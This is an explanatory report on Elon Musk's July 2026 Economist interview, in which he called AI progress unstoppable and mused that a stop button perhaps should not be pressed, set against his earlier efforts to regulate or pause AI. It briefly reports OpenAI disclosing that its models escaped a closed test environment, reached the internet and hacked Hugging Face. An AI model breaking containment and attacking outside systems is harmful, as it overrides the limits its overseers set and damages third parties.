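# Elon Musk's claim that AI cannot be stopped: the July 2026 Economist interview

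## What did Musk say about stopping AI?

In July 2026 Elon Musk, the world's richest man and the head of an AI company, told The Economist that he could see no way to stop the progress of AI and robots. He added that if a stop button existed, people should perhaps leave it alone, and said he was enjoying the ride. The remarks stood out because Musk had warned for about ten years that AI might end badly for humanity. He had also signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training more powerful AI systems, as Mollman (2023) recounts in *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause*.

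### The setting

Musk runs Tesla, which makes electric cars and is developing humanoid robots, and SpaceX, which launches rockets and operates the Starlink satellite internet service. SpaceX absorbed his AI company, xAI, on 2 February 2026, according to Wealth Professional's *SpaceX begins launch sequence with historic IPO filing*. xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, makes the chatbot Grok. Like Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, it is a frontier lab, a company that builds frontier models, the most capable AI models at the time.

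Musk could order at least one frontier AI lab to stop, because he kept control of SpaceX when it listed its shares on 12 June 2026. Fortune (2026) put his share of the votes after the offering at roughly 82.4%, enough to elect or remove most of the board by himself. The listing was the largest stock-market debut in history and made him the first trillionaire, as Bloomberg reported in *What to Know About SpaceX’s Record-Breaking IPO* (2026).

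Zanny Minton Beddoes, The Economist's editor-in-chief, interviewed Musk for 90 minutes at a Tesla factory in Texas for the programme The Insider. The magazine's write-up, *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*, describes it as his first extended interview since the SpaceX listing. They mainly discussed AI, and spent much of the rest of the interview on European politics, Ukraine and Musk's time cutting US government spending.

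Minton Beddoes recorded the interview on Monday 20 July and The Economist published it on Thursday 23 July, according to *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Some outlets confused the two dates, including the Chinese-language financial site cnyes, which gave 23 July as the day of the conversation in *馬斯克:AI浪潮無法阻擋* (2026).

On the Tuesday between the interview's recording and its release, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a closed environment during a test of their hacking skills, reached the internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face had reported the week before that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, but it did not yet know whose, as Fatimah (2026) explains in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*. Musk therefore made his cheerful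 remarks before OpenAI's admission, but the audience heard them on Thursday, two days after it. The News International's *Musk says 'enjoy the ride' on AI, hours before control crisis* (2026) correctly dates the recording to the day before the disclosure but wrongly places the release before it too.

### The forecasts behind the stance

Minton Beddoes began by asking what the world would be like in ten years if he succeeded. Musk said he expected AI by then to far exceed the sum of human intelligence, and guessed that it might pass that sum in around five years (2031). He said AI could then do everything better than people, "apart from being human, perhaps". This describes superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual tasks. He did not say how to add up human intelligence, so it is hard to tell what would make the forecast true.

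Musk then turned to abundance, his word for a future in which AI and robots supply more goods and services than people can use. In The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk*, he argues that an economy consists of producing goods and providing services. AI is advancing fast but still works mostly inside computers because it lacks hands, which humanoid robots would give it. Vast numbers of robots with vast amounts of intelligence would then create a "quasi-infinite economy". He said anyone could have anything they could think of, and money would not matter in 2036. Musk called this the most likely outcome, and the one thing he named that could derail it was a global thermonuclear war "or something like that".

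Musk expects both abundance and the loss of human control, and he did not name the second as a threat to the first. He said it would be vanity to think he would control an AI vastly smarter than himself. He thinks people can and should try to give AI good values, and he believes that a "maximally truth-seeking" and curious AI will foster humanity. Minton Beddoes asked whether he was sure that humans would no longer be in control in ten years. He replied, "I think it is unlikely," and his comparison with chimpanzees makes clear he meant it was unlikely that humans still would be. He said the gap in intelligence would put humans roughly where chimpanzees are now, and that it is hard to imagine chimpanzees in charge.

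### The exchange on stopping AI

Two automatic transcripts of the interview are in circulation. Neither is fully reliable, but they agree almost word for word on the sentences about stopping AI. The transcript of the full video has no speaker names and renders "thermonuclear war" as "global pandemic. war". The other covers a ten-minute clip that The Economist released as *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), and it attributes to Minton Beddoes a speech about founding OpenAI that can only be Musk's.

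Minton Beddoes introduced the subject by listing Musk's past statements about AI. Ten years earlier, he had said that humans would at best be the pet Labradors of self-improving AI. Musk interjected that "Labradors are pretty happy creatures." In 2023 he had asked for a slowdown, which he now played down as one signature among many. In 2025 he had put the chance of killer robots wiping out humanity at 10 to 20%. Researchers call such a figure a P(doom), a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Minton Beddoes said he had sounded worried then but seemed very relaxed now, and asked whether he had changed his view.

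Musk first said that the risk was "not zero", and that his "philosophical conclusion" was to look on the bright side. Most of the later argument is about the two claims he made next. The first, the inevitability claim, is that no one can stop the progress of AI and robots. He said he couldn't "see any way to really stop this incredible momentum". The second is the stop-button claim. He said he thought "at times" that "perhaps even if there was a stop button, we probably shouldn't press it", because abundance was the most likely outcome.

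Neither the inevitability claim nor the stop-button claim implies the other. Someone could believe that nobody is able to stop AI and bitterly regret it, or believe that governments could stop AI next year and be glad that they won't. The inevitability claim is about what people have the power to do, so its truth doesn't depend on whether the future is good, while the stop-button claim depends on the forecast of abundance.

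Musk expressed more confidence that AI cannot be stopped than he did about the stop button. He qualified the first claim only lightly, saying he could not see a way to stop it. His sentence about the stop button included "at times", "perhaps" and "probably", and the fuller transcript also has "sort of". "At times" changes the meaning most, because it presumably means he thinks something else at other times, though he did not say what.

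Minton Beddoes said Musk now seemed to have decided that AI was inevitable, and summed up his view as "Let's hope for the best and go for the ride." Musk answered, "Yes, pretty much," and changed her phrase to "Let's enjoy the ride", which he called his philosophy "at this point". He also accepted her word "inevitable" and went on to speak of "inexorable progress", which means much the same. "Let's enjoy the ride" expresses an attitude, not a further claim about what will happen or what anyone should do.

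Musk ended that answer with "Even if I wanted to stop it, I couldn't." This is narrower than the inevitability claim because it covers only his own power, and it is right. He could halt training at xAI tomorrow, but Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the Chinese labs would carry on. His inability to stop AI alone does not settle whether governments or the labs together could, and he made both claims in this answer without distinguishing them.

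Minton Beddoes returned to the 10 to 20% figure. Musk replied by bringing up the eventual heat death of the universe. When she asked whether he would board a rocket with those odds of blowing up, he said yes, if nothing could be done about it. A summary published alongside the transcript of *Elon Musk on AI* describes him as maintaining that figure, but in the conversation only Minton Beddoes stated it, and Musk neither repeated nor withdrew it.

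Musk then came closest to making an argument, by describing his own history with AI. He said he had declined to take part in AI for a long time, then created OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, which had "more or less a monopoly" at the time. Anthropic later spun out of OpenAI, and by July 2026 he regarded it as the leader in the field. His actions had thus sped AI up, which he said he had not really intended. "It just seems like all roads lead to acceleration of AI," he said, so one could be sad about it or "join the club, I suppose". The interviewer observed that he had certainly joined, and he agreed.

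This is weak evidence that AI cannot be stopped. It shows that founding a rival lab out of worry about AI added to the race, but it has little bearing on responses that do not involve building more AI. Even if "no one can stop it", it does not follow that one should "join the club". A person who thought AI unstoppable could still decline to build it, as Musk says he once did. The choice he offered between being sad and joining in also leaves out other options, such as pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capability without halting it, so that safety work can catch up.

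Fatalism is the view that an outcome will come whatever one does, so trying to prevent it is pointless. Musk did not use the word, but The Economist's editors did in a leader criticising his tone, as InternetUA reported in *The Economist розкритикував прогнози Маска про ШІ* (2026). The label fits what he said about the arrival of superintelligence, which he seems to have regarded as fixed. It fits less well what he said about the consequences, which he seems to have regarded as still partly open. He said the one thing people can try to do is "minimize the probability of the bad outcome". When Minton Beddoes asked whether he thought controlling the risks was impossible too, he responded with a plan for rival labs to test each other's models before release.

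### What the headlines dropped

Little of this appeared in the coverage. Advanced Television's *Musk* (2026) attributed the quotation "AI is inevitable" to him and reported that he saw no point in trying to stop AI or slow it down. Musk had talked about stopping AI, and although his line about acceleration suggests he is also pessimistic about slowing it, he never said that slowing it was impossible. cnyes turned "probably shouldn't press it" into a resolve never to press it, and said that he had completely reversed his earlier views.

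GMX's article *Elon Musk urges public to 'enjoy the ride' with AI* presented Musk's account of his own philosophy as advice. This is a smaller error, since "let's" does include other people. The News International wrote of his "dismissal of AI safety concerns", which is hard to reconcile with his having just said that the risk was not zero and that labs should check one another's models.

Coverage also dropped the hedges from Musk's forecasts. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Melts Down Over Perfectly Normal Questions in Wild New Interview* reported him as insisting that AI would exceed human intelligence in five years and that humans would not be in charge in ten. He had said "my guess" about the first and "unlikely" about the second. The full title of The Economist's clip likewise states without qualification that humans "will no longer be in control in ten years". The Economist's written article mentions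 neither the stop button nor the ride.

### His own qualifications

Stopping AI came up again about 25 minutes later, while they were discussing jobs. Minton Beddoes said that people might become so scared that they would try to stop it, and added that maybe they couldn't. She suggested that nationalisation, a far-left government and exorbitant taxes might follow. Musk did not address whether frightened voters could stop AI, though this was the most direct challenge in the interview to his claim that it is inevitable. He talked instead about how AI made him feel, saying that on any given day he had gone "from exhilaration to terror".

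She asked where he was right now. He said he was not trying to be Candide, Voltaire's hero, who is taught that all is for the best. "I'm saying there is some risk," he said. If his feelings about AI do swing this far within a day, he probably meant "at times" in the stop-button sentence literally, and the claim describes his better moods more than a settled judgement.

Near the end she asked whether he was more confident in his forecasts about AI or in his political ones, which included civil war in Britain. He said that people call the coming of digital superintelligence the singularity, by analogy with a black hole, "because you don't know what's going to happen after that". He was still fairly definite about timing, predicting that AI and robots would dominate everything in less than ten years and that the singularity was about ten years off. Two days later, after OpenAI's disclosure,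 he replied to a post about recent AI advances with "We are in the Singularity," as Quiroz-Gutierrez noted. But the case for not pressing the stop button depends on what happens after the singularity. Musk had called abundance the most likely outcome at the start of the interview, yet by the end he was saying that nobody knows what will follow.

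## What had he done to slow AI before?

Musk has been acting on his worries about AI since at least 2013. He tried to buy one lab and helped to found two others, paid for safety research, lobbied a president and state governors, and backed a bill in California. He publicly asked AI companies to stop training more powerful models only once, in the open letter of March 2023.

### DeepMind, the demon and the research grants

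Musk first tried to change the course of AI by trying to buy the AI company DeepMind. This account comes from Musk's *Complaint* (2024), which his lawyers filed to open his first lawsuit against OpenAI, so it is his side of events. In 2012 he met Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, who stressed to him how dangerous AI could become. At the end of 2013 he learned that Google was planning to buy the company. He and Luke Nosek, a co-founder of PayPal, tried to raise the money to buy it themselves. In a final hour-long call, Musk told Hassabis that Larry Page, then the head of Google, should not control the future of AI. Google bought DeepMind in 2014. If Musk had bought DeepMind, it would presumably have kept building AI under his ownership instead.

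In October 2014 he told an audience at MIT that with AI "we are summoning the demon". He guessed that AI was humanity's biggest existential threat, and said he was increasingly inclined to favour some regulatory oversight, perhaps national and international. The speech required no sacrifice from him and did not lead to a regulator, but people remembered the phrase. Three months later, socalTECH's *SpaceX's Elon Musk Puts Up $10M To Fend Off Killer Robot Armies* (2015) referred to the phrase in reporting his next step.

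Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit founded in 2014 to reduce large-scale risks from technology. According to Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that added its own money, he announced the gift after an FLI conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015. A long list of AI researchers had signed an open letter calling for work on making AI robust and beneficial. *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (Siegel, 2015) reproduces the FLI announcement, in which Musk said he agreed with the researchers.

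FLI divided the money among 37 projects. According to Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*, they included a $136,000 study of how to keep AI weapons under "meaningful human control", and a further $1.5 million went to a research centre that Oxford and Cambridge would run. University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) predicted that the grant would make its Future of Humanity Institute the largest in the world working on smarter-than-human AI. Oxford closed that institute in April 2024. CSER (2015), the Cambridge partner, which had Musk as an adviser, noted that most of the $10 million would go to technical AI research. The grants did not require recipients to slow their work. The gift is relevant here mainly because FLI later wrote the pause letter.

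### OpenAI as a counterweight

Musk has consistently said he helped to found OpenAI because he did not want Google to have advanced AI to itself. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that in court in April 2026 he traced the lab to an insult from Page. Page had called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over the digital life-forms of the future. Musk placed the conversation in 2015. His own *Complaint* puts the insult in 2013, so his memory may have changed over time, but in both versions Page's lack of concern alarmed him.

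In 2015 Musk pursued both AI regulation and a rival lab. He met President Obama, explained the dangers of AI and argued for regulation, which never came. In March of that year Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, asked him to help draft an open letter to the US government on the need to regulate AI. Musk's *Second Amended Complaint* (2025) describes the two men drafting the letter and approaching possible signatories.

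On 25 May 2015, Altman sent Musk an email that is now an exhibit in the case. He wrote that he had been thinking about whether it was possible to stop humanity from developing AI, and "I think the answer is almost definitely not." If it was going to happen, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project" for AI, run through a nonprofit, and promised to support all regulation. Musk replied two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation."

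Altman's reasoning is close to the "join the club" argument that Musk gave The Economist eleven years later. Musk's four-word reply does not show that he agreed in 2015 that nobody could stop AI, and his lawyers quote Altman's email as evidence that Altman was courting him. Still, Musk went on to fund the lab that Altman had proposed on that assumption.

On 24 June Altman sent Musk a fuller plan for the lab. He offered to leave Musk's name off the letter to the government and proposed holding it back until the lab was under way. Musk replied, "Agree on all." OpenAI announced its founding in December 2015, with Musk and Altman as co-chairs.

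Musk spent more on OpenAI than on anything else he did about AI before 2023. He told his co-founders to announce $1 billion in funding and said he would cover whatever others did not provide. In the end he donated at least $38 million, by Roytburg's account, and left in 2018 after losing a struggle with Altman over who would run a planned for-profit arm. He later sued, accusing OpenAI of betraying its nonprofit mission. OpenAI has replied with a November 2015 email in which Musk suggested "a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit", an ordinary company alongside a charity.

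A jury rejected Musk's claims against OpenAI on 18 May 2026 after two hours of deliberation. It found that he had sued too late and did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken its promises (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). OpenAI did become the counterweight to Google that Musk had wanted. By March 2023 it had built GPT-4, and Musk and thousands of others then asked that no one build a more powerful model.

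### The appeal to the governors

In July 2017 Musk told US state governors at a National Governors Association meeting in Rhode Island that AI was a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilisation, and asked them to regulate it early. He said regulation normally comes after a run of disasters, a public outcry and years of delay, which would be too late for AI. He wanted a regulator to start by learning as much as possible about what was happening in AI, then make rules once it understood.

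He kept up the warnings that summer. In August he posted that AI carried "vastly more risk than North Korea", and in September that competition between countries for AI superiority was the most likely cause of a third world war (Fortune, 2023). The September post named China, Russia and "soon all countries" with strong computer science. He evidently already saw AI as a race between states, which is one of the main reasons people give for thinking nobody can stop it.

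The appeal produced very little. In an interview six years later, Max Tegmark, the MIT professor who is president of FLI, said of AI regulation that "we have none at all in the United States" (Albergotti, 2023, *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*).

### The pause letter of March 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. The Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), is dated 22 March and was published around 29 March. The signatories called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors". If the labs could not agree on a pause quickly, the signatories wanted governments to "step in and institute a moratorium".

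During the pause, the labs and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit and oversee. The protocols were meant to ensure that any system following them was safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories also wanted new regulators for AI, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks to tell real material from synthetic, liability for harm, and public money for safety research. They said society had already paused other potentially catastrophic technologies, such as human cloning.

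The request was narrower than its reputation. The signatories asked for a six-month pause on training systems stronger than GPT-4, which only a few companies could do. They did not ask anyone to withdraw a product or to stop AI research in general. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute defended the six-month limit by saying that others could not catch up in that time. It also conceded that the governance measures would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", but the pause was meant to help build the political will for them.

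The letter was imprecise about which systems it covered and how long the pause would last. "More powerful than GPT-4" has no exact meaning, and FLI suggested using the amount of computation in a training run as a stand-in, with a threshold still to be chosen. Six months was a minimum, and the signatories did not say what should happen if the labs had no adequate protocols by then. Read strictly, that could have meant a much longer pause, but FLI presented it as a short one, and nearly everyone, including Musk, discussed it that way.

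FLI's staff wrote the letter in consultation with AI experts such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several nonprofits. The other signatories saw it only when FLI asked them to sign. They included the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the economist Daron Acemoglu and the physicist John Hopfield, whose work on neural networks later won him a Nobel prize. Emad Mostaque, who ran the image-generation company Stability AI, and a few researchers at DeepMind also signed. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the companies a pause would have bound, did not sign.

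Mollman collected some of the objections to a pause that June. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had just left Google to warn about AI, thought a pause made no sense because the research would happen in China if it did not happen in America. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called it a collective action problem, meaning that each lab would lose by stopping alone even if all might gain by stopping together. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, said a pause was "not plausibly implementable" and thought the talk of extinction was a waste of time. Coulter (2023), in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, reported that four AI experts also complained that the letter cited their work.

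### A company in Nevada

Musk had registered a company called X.AI in Nevada on 9 March 2023, thirteen days before the date on the letter, with himself as its only director. The press found the filing in mid-April. That month he said on Fox News that he would build a "maximum truth-seeking AI", which he called TruthGPT. In July he launched xAI, though he was still saying he would pause advanced AI if he could.

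It was somewhat hypocritical of Musk to sign a letter deploring an "out-of-control race" while preparing to enter it. But he broke none of the letter's terms. It called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which did not rule out registering a company. xAI released its first model, Grok-1, in November 2023, after the six months were over, and by xAI's own tests it was weaker than GPT-4.

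The same facts show that the pause would have done Musk little harm. It would have held OpenAI back for six months while leaving xAI free to hire, buy chips and train smaller models. Outsiders can't tell whether that was a motive for signing, but he had been voicing the same fears since 2014, when he had no AI company to protect, which is evidence against it.

Musk's lawyers later presented his new company, xAI, as a sign of good faith. The *Second Amended Complaint* states that he made xAI a public benefit corporation because he saw advanced AI as an existential threat. In Nevada, this legal form requires an annual report on the company's effect on society. xAI had dropped that status by May 2024, a year before the lawyers filed the complaint.

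### The six months that followed

No lab announced a pause, and Gizmodo (2023) concluded that "the so-called pause was more like a firing gun." Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time, so OpenAI may have stayed within the limit for a while. But he was describing its plans, not making a promise to FLI, and he complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. Google said in May that it was training Gemini, its answer to GPT-4. In July, Anthropic released Claude 2 and Meta released Llama 2, which anyone could download. Neither model clearly surpassed GPT-4, so both releases could have complied with the letter, but the two companies were plainly still competing.

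Politicians paid more attention. When the six months ran out, the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023) listed a stronger draft of the EU's AI law, hearings in the US Congress, emergency meetings at the White House and a coming summit in Britain. The institute wanted to show results, and GPT-4 and ChatGPT would have drawn some of this attention without the letter. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and AI critic who had signed the letter, wrote in the same press release that there had been "a lot of talk" but no new laws.

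FLI's own aims had also shifted, from a pause to a slowdown. Its executive director, Anthony Aguirre, now hoped the British summit would be a way of "slowing down" AI, which Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) called a subtle reframing of the original goal.

Musk had given up on the pause much sooner, if he ever expected it to happen. At the VivaTech conference in Paris on 16 June 2023, less than three months into the six months it was meant to last, he said he "didn't think anyone would actually agree" to it, but had wanted to say for the record that he thought there should be one.

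Musk could have sincerely wanted a pause without expecting one. Tegmark, who led the campaign, told Albergotti in September that he had never expected an immediate pause either, and that his main goal had been to make people feel safe discussing whether to slow down. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of FLI, said that he and others had "wanted to see how people responded". In the same interview, though, Tegmark attacked the "disturbing defeatism" of people who call superintelligence inevitable, as Musk was doing by 2026. Tegmark compared their attitude to convincing a country that it is bound to lose a war.

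### "Like 500 people"

When Minton Beddoes brought up the letter in July 2026, Musk described himself as "one of many, like 500 people". The recorded signature counts were higher and kept growing.

| Date | Signatures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 29 March 2023 | more than 1,100 | Fortune (2023) |
| 31 March 2023 | more than 1,800 | Coulter |
| 5 May 2023 | 27,565 | Future of Life Institute |
| September 2023 | more than 30,000 | Future of Life Institute |

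His figure of "like 500" was obviously not meant as an exact count. It is less than half the count in the first day's coverage and about a sixtieth of the later total. He may have been remembering the list as it stood when he signed. The early counts are also a little unreliable, because someone shared the letter on social media before FLI was ready and people added false names to it.

The phrase "one of many" is more misleading than the number. It is fair about the drafting, since Musk wrote none of the letter. But FLI put him fourth on its list of prominent signatories, and headlines typically named him alone, as in Perrigo (2023), *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes*. He also had a closer tie to FLI than most signatories. ThePrint carried an early Reuters report that the Musk Foundation was FLI's primary funder, but Reuters corrected a later story to say that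 it was a major donor, not the primary one.

### The referee

Musk next proposed a referee for AI. He raised the idea after a closed meeting with US senators in September 2023 and developed it on 1 November at the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. He wanted an independent third party to observe the leading AI companies and sound the alarm if something worried it. He said he did not know what fair rules would look like and that insight had to come before oversight, which was more or less what he had told the governors in 2017.

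The referee he described could sound the alarm but would have had no power to block a model or halt a training run. He got something fairly close to this. At the summit, Britain announced an AI Safety Institute to test new models, and several leading companies agreed to let governments examine their models before release. The arrangement was voluntary, and the institute could not forbid a release.

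xAI itself made a stronger promise six months later. At the follow-up summit in Seoul in May 2024 it was one of sixteen companies to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company undertook to define risks it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below that level. Such a promise is only as good as the thresholds, which each company sets for itself, and nobody can enforce it. It does at least describe circumstances in which Musk's own lab would have to stop.

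### The California bill

On 26 August 2024 Musk backed SB 1047, a bill by the California state senator Scott Wiener. He called the decision "a tough call" that would "make some people upset", but thought the state should probably pass the bill. He said he had been advocating AI regulation for more than twenty years.

The bill mainly applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety and security protocol and build in the ability to shut the model down completely. It would then have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable "critical harm", such as a weapon causing mass casualties or a cyberattack doing at least $500 million of damage. It could not have released a model that carried an unreasonable risk of such harm. The bill also required yearly outside audits and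 reports to the state's attorney general within 72 hours of a safety incident, and it protected whistleblowers. The attorney general could have sued companies that broke the rules.

Less than two years before Musk mused that perhaps a stop button should not be pressed, he had supported a law that would have required each AI company to have one for its own models. The law would not have created a stop button for AI as a whole.

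Supporting the bill was also less comfortable for Musk than signing an open letter, because the bill would probably have covered xAI's next generation of models. By August 2024 xAI was training models at a very large new computing centre in Memphis. Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed the bill, so Musk was breaking with much of the industry, although he was also suing OpenAI at the time.

The legislature passed SB 1047 at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Newsom argued that the bill covered models based on their size and cost rather than how people used them, that smaller models might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. In the *Second Amended Complaint*, Musk's lawyers blame OpenAI for the "successful killing" of the bill. OpenAI lobbied against it, but so did many others, and Newsom made the decision. A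 year later he signed a lighter law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

### Halting, regulating and building

Musk mostly asked for regulation, and none of what he asked for became binding law. He made the case in the MIT speech, the meeting with Obama, the unfinished letter to the US government, the appeal to the governors, the call for a referee and his support for SB 1047. These efforts required little of him beyond time and some goodwill, though SB 1047 would have put duties on his own company. His requests grew more specific over the decade, from "some regulatory oversight" in 2014 to a bill with thresholds, audits and penalties.

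Musk's money went mainly into building AI. He gave OpenAI nearly four times as much as he gave the Future of Life Institute for safety research, and xAI has since received far more capital than both combined. His bid for DeepMind also counts as building, because he wanted to own the leading lab or at least keep it from Google. He said in 2026 that his efforts to build AI had sped up its development.

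Only the 2023 letter was an attempt to halt AI, and even that was partly a call for regulation. xAI's promise at Seoul was the next closest, but it bound only xAI, under conditions xAI would define. As far as is publicly known, Musk never funded a campaign for a moratorium or offered to stop xAI if its rivals would stop too. He hardly tried to stop AI, so his record is weak evidence about whether anyone can.

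FLI now grades the labs on safety. In its July 2026 index, published about two weeks before the Economist interview, xAI fell from fourth to seventh and received a failing grade, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause.

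## When did his view of stopping AI change?

Musk had believed for at least three years that nobody can stop AI when he repeated the claim to The Economist. For most of that time he also said he would slow AI down if he could, most recently in December 2025. In July 2026 he suggested for the first time, with heavy hedging, that perhaps people should not stop it.

The table below gives his main statements on three questions. A dash means that the remarks discussed here from that occasion don't answer the question.

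| Date | Occasion | Could anyone stop AI? | Would he have stopped it? | Odds of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2015 | StarTalk | – | Urged caution | No figure |
| September 2018 | Joe Rogan's podcast | Trying to slow it had been "futile" | Had tried to slow it | No figure; "could be terrible" or great |
| July 2023 | Launch of xAI | A pause was not "realistic" | Yes, he would pause it | Less likely than a good outcome, but "not 0%" |
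| November 2023 | Talk with Rishi Sunak | – | – | No figure; "most likely" positive |
| October 2024 | Riyadh summit | – | – | 10 to 20% that it "goes bad" |
| 2025 | Ted Cruz's podcast | – | – | 10 to 20% that robots wipe out humanity |
| July 2025 | Launch of Grok 4 | – | – | No figure; most likely good |
| December 2025 | Katie Miller's podcast | He could not even slow it | He would "certainly" slow it | No figure |
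| January 2026 | Moonshots podcast | "Fatalistic" | – | No figure |
| February 2026 | Interview with Patel and Collison | No one could control it once built | – | No figure |
| March 2026 | Abundance Summit | – | – | About 20%, perhaps less, that it is not "great" |
| July 2026 | The Economist | No | Perhaps not | "Not zero" |

### An old belief

Minton Beddoes suggested in July 2026 that Musk had only now decided AI was inevitable. Her earliest example of his worries was his remark about pet Labradors, which he made to the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson in StarTalk's *The Future of Humanity with Elon Musk*. StarTalk's *Sunday* (2015) announced the episode for 22 March 2015. Musk described a machine that could reprogram itself to be smarter, around the clock, on millions of computers, and said people would be its pet Labrador "if we're lucky".

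He was mainly worried about what goal such a machine would have. If people told it to maximise human happiness, it might kill everyone who was unhappy and inject the rest with dopamine and serotonin. But he asked only for caution and did not discuss whether anyone could stop AI. He also called himself "quite optimistic about the future", though by then he was talking about civilisation in general. In 2015, then, he was already somewhat worried and somewhat relaxed, the two attitudes that Minton Beddoes contrasted.

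By September 2018 Musk sounded more resigned. In The Joe Rogan Experience (2018), the comedian Joe Rogan asked him whether AI was one of his main worries. Musk said yes, but less than before, "mostly due to taking more of a fatalistic attitude". He said he had tried for years to convince people to slow AI down and regulate it, but "this was futile" and nobody had listened.

This is weaker than the inevitability claim, because Musk was saying that he had failed to persuade people, and he left open that others might succeed. When Rogan asked whether people had become more willing to listen, he answered, "Maybe they will. So far they haven't." He compared AI with seat belts, which the car industry fought for more than a decade before regulators required them. He complained, as he had to the state governors a year earlier, that regulators would act too late. He was certain only that people would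 not control AI once it arrived.

Musk had already said much of this in 2018. When Rogan suggested that Musk worried less because he had given up some hope, Musk answered "Pretty much." He gave the same answer in the Economist interview when Minton Beddoes said he was hoping for the best.

He also told Rogan in 2018 that "if you can't beat it, join it", but by joining he meant merging human brains with AI, through implants from his company Neuralink, so that people could keep up with it. By 2026, joining the club meant building AI, and his fatalism had become a reason to compete.

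On 12 July 2023, the day he launched xAI, Musk made his first clear statement that AI could not be stopped, in a live audio discussion on Twitter with two members of Congress, Ro Khanna and Mike Gallagher. NBC San Diego's *Musk Discusses His New Company XAI, ‘Superintelligence,' and China* quotes him as saying that he would "press pause on AI or really advanced AI" if he could, but "It doesn't seem like that is realistic." He had decided to build a good AI instead. Less than four months earlier, he had signed the letter asking for a pause.

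Musk sounded more hopeful about governments that evening than he did in his remark about the pause. He had recently talked about AI safety with senior officials in China, and he said they seemed struck by the idea that a superintelligence could supplant the Communist Party. He thought China would be open to an international framework for regulating AI. Gallagher, who chaired the House committee on China, replied that such fears would not be enough to slow China's AI work. If Musk was right, China's leaders had a selfish reason to restrain AI, which makes a joint pause look more realistic than he said.

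In his 2026 interviews, Musk often talked about controlling AI rather than stopping it. On 5 February (Ma, 2026, *Elon Musk warns the U.S. is ‘1,000% going to go bankrupt’*), he spoke with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe. In the transcript published by Collison's podcast, Cheeky Pint, Musk imagines a million times more machine intelligence than human intelligence and says it would be "foolish" to assume that people could keep control of it.

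He may well be right that people could not control such an AI, but that doesn't mean they couldn't decline to build it. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, made this objection at the time, replying that people could still call for an international ban on developing superintelligence. His reply appears in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026). Musk had been fairly sure since 2018 that nobody would control AI, but that belief does not establish that AI cannot be stopped.

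### The wish to slow it down

Musk's clearest statement that he would prefer AI to advance more slowly is also one of his latest. He made it on the Katie Miller Podcast, in *Doge, AI, Mars, and the Future of Humanity* (2025), which premiered on 10 December 2025. Miller, a former aide of his, asked about his prediction that nobody would have to work. He said people often confused what he predicted with what he wanted, and that he wished to separate the two. He then said, "If I could, I would certainly slow down AI and robotics, but I can't."

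He added that AI was advancing very rapidly "whether I like it or not". Miller asked whether AI kept him up at night. Musk said that it used to, and had given him nightmares for days on end, but asked what he was supposed to do about it.

In that answer he said that he could not slow AI and, without hedging, that he wished he could. His July 2023 statement has the same form, so for two and a half years he apparently regretted that AI could not go slower while his company helped to speed it up.

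Four weeks later he gave a reason to want AI to arrive. In Moonshots (2026), released on 6 January, he told the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis and his co-host Dave Blundin that the United States would go bankrupt without AI and robots. He argued that interest on the national debt already exceeded the military budget and was still growing, so only a huge rise in output could save the country. He repeated the argument to Patel and Collison in February, when he put the chance of bankruptcy without AI at "1,000%", and again in March.

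Anyone who believes this has a strong reason not to press a stop button. Musk did not draw that conclusion in these interviews, and someone could accept the argument and still want AI to come somewhat more slowly, as long as it came in time to pay the debt. Still, he mentioned no serious harm from not having AI in his December answer to Miller, and by January he was describing one.

### The odds hardly moved

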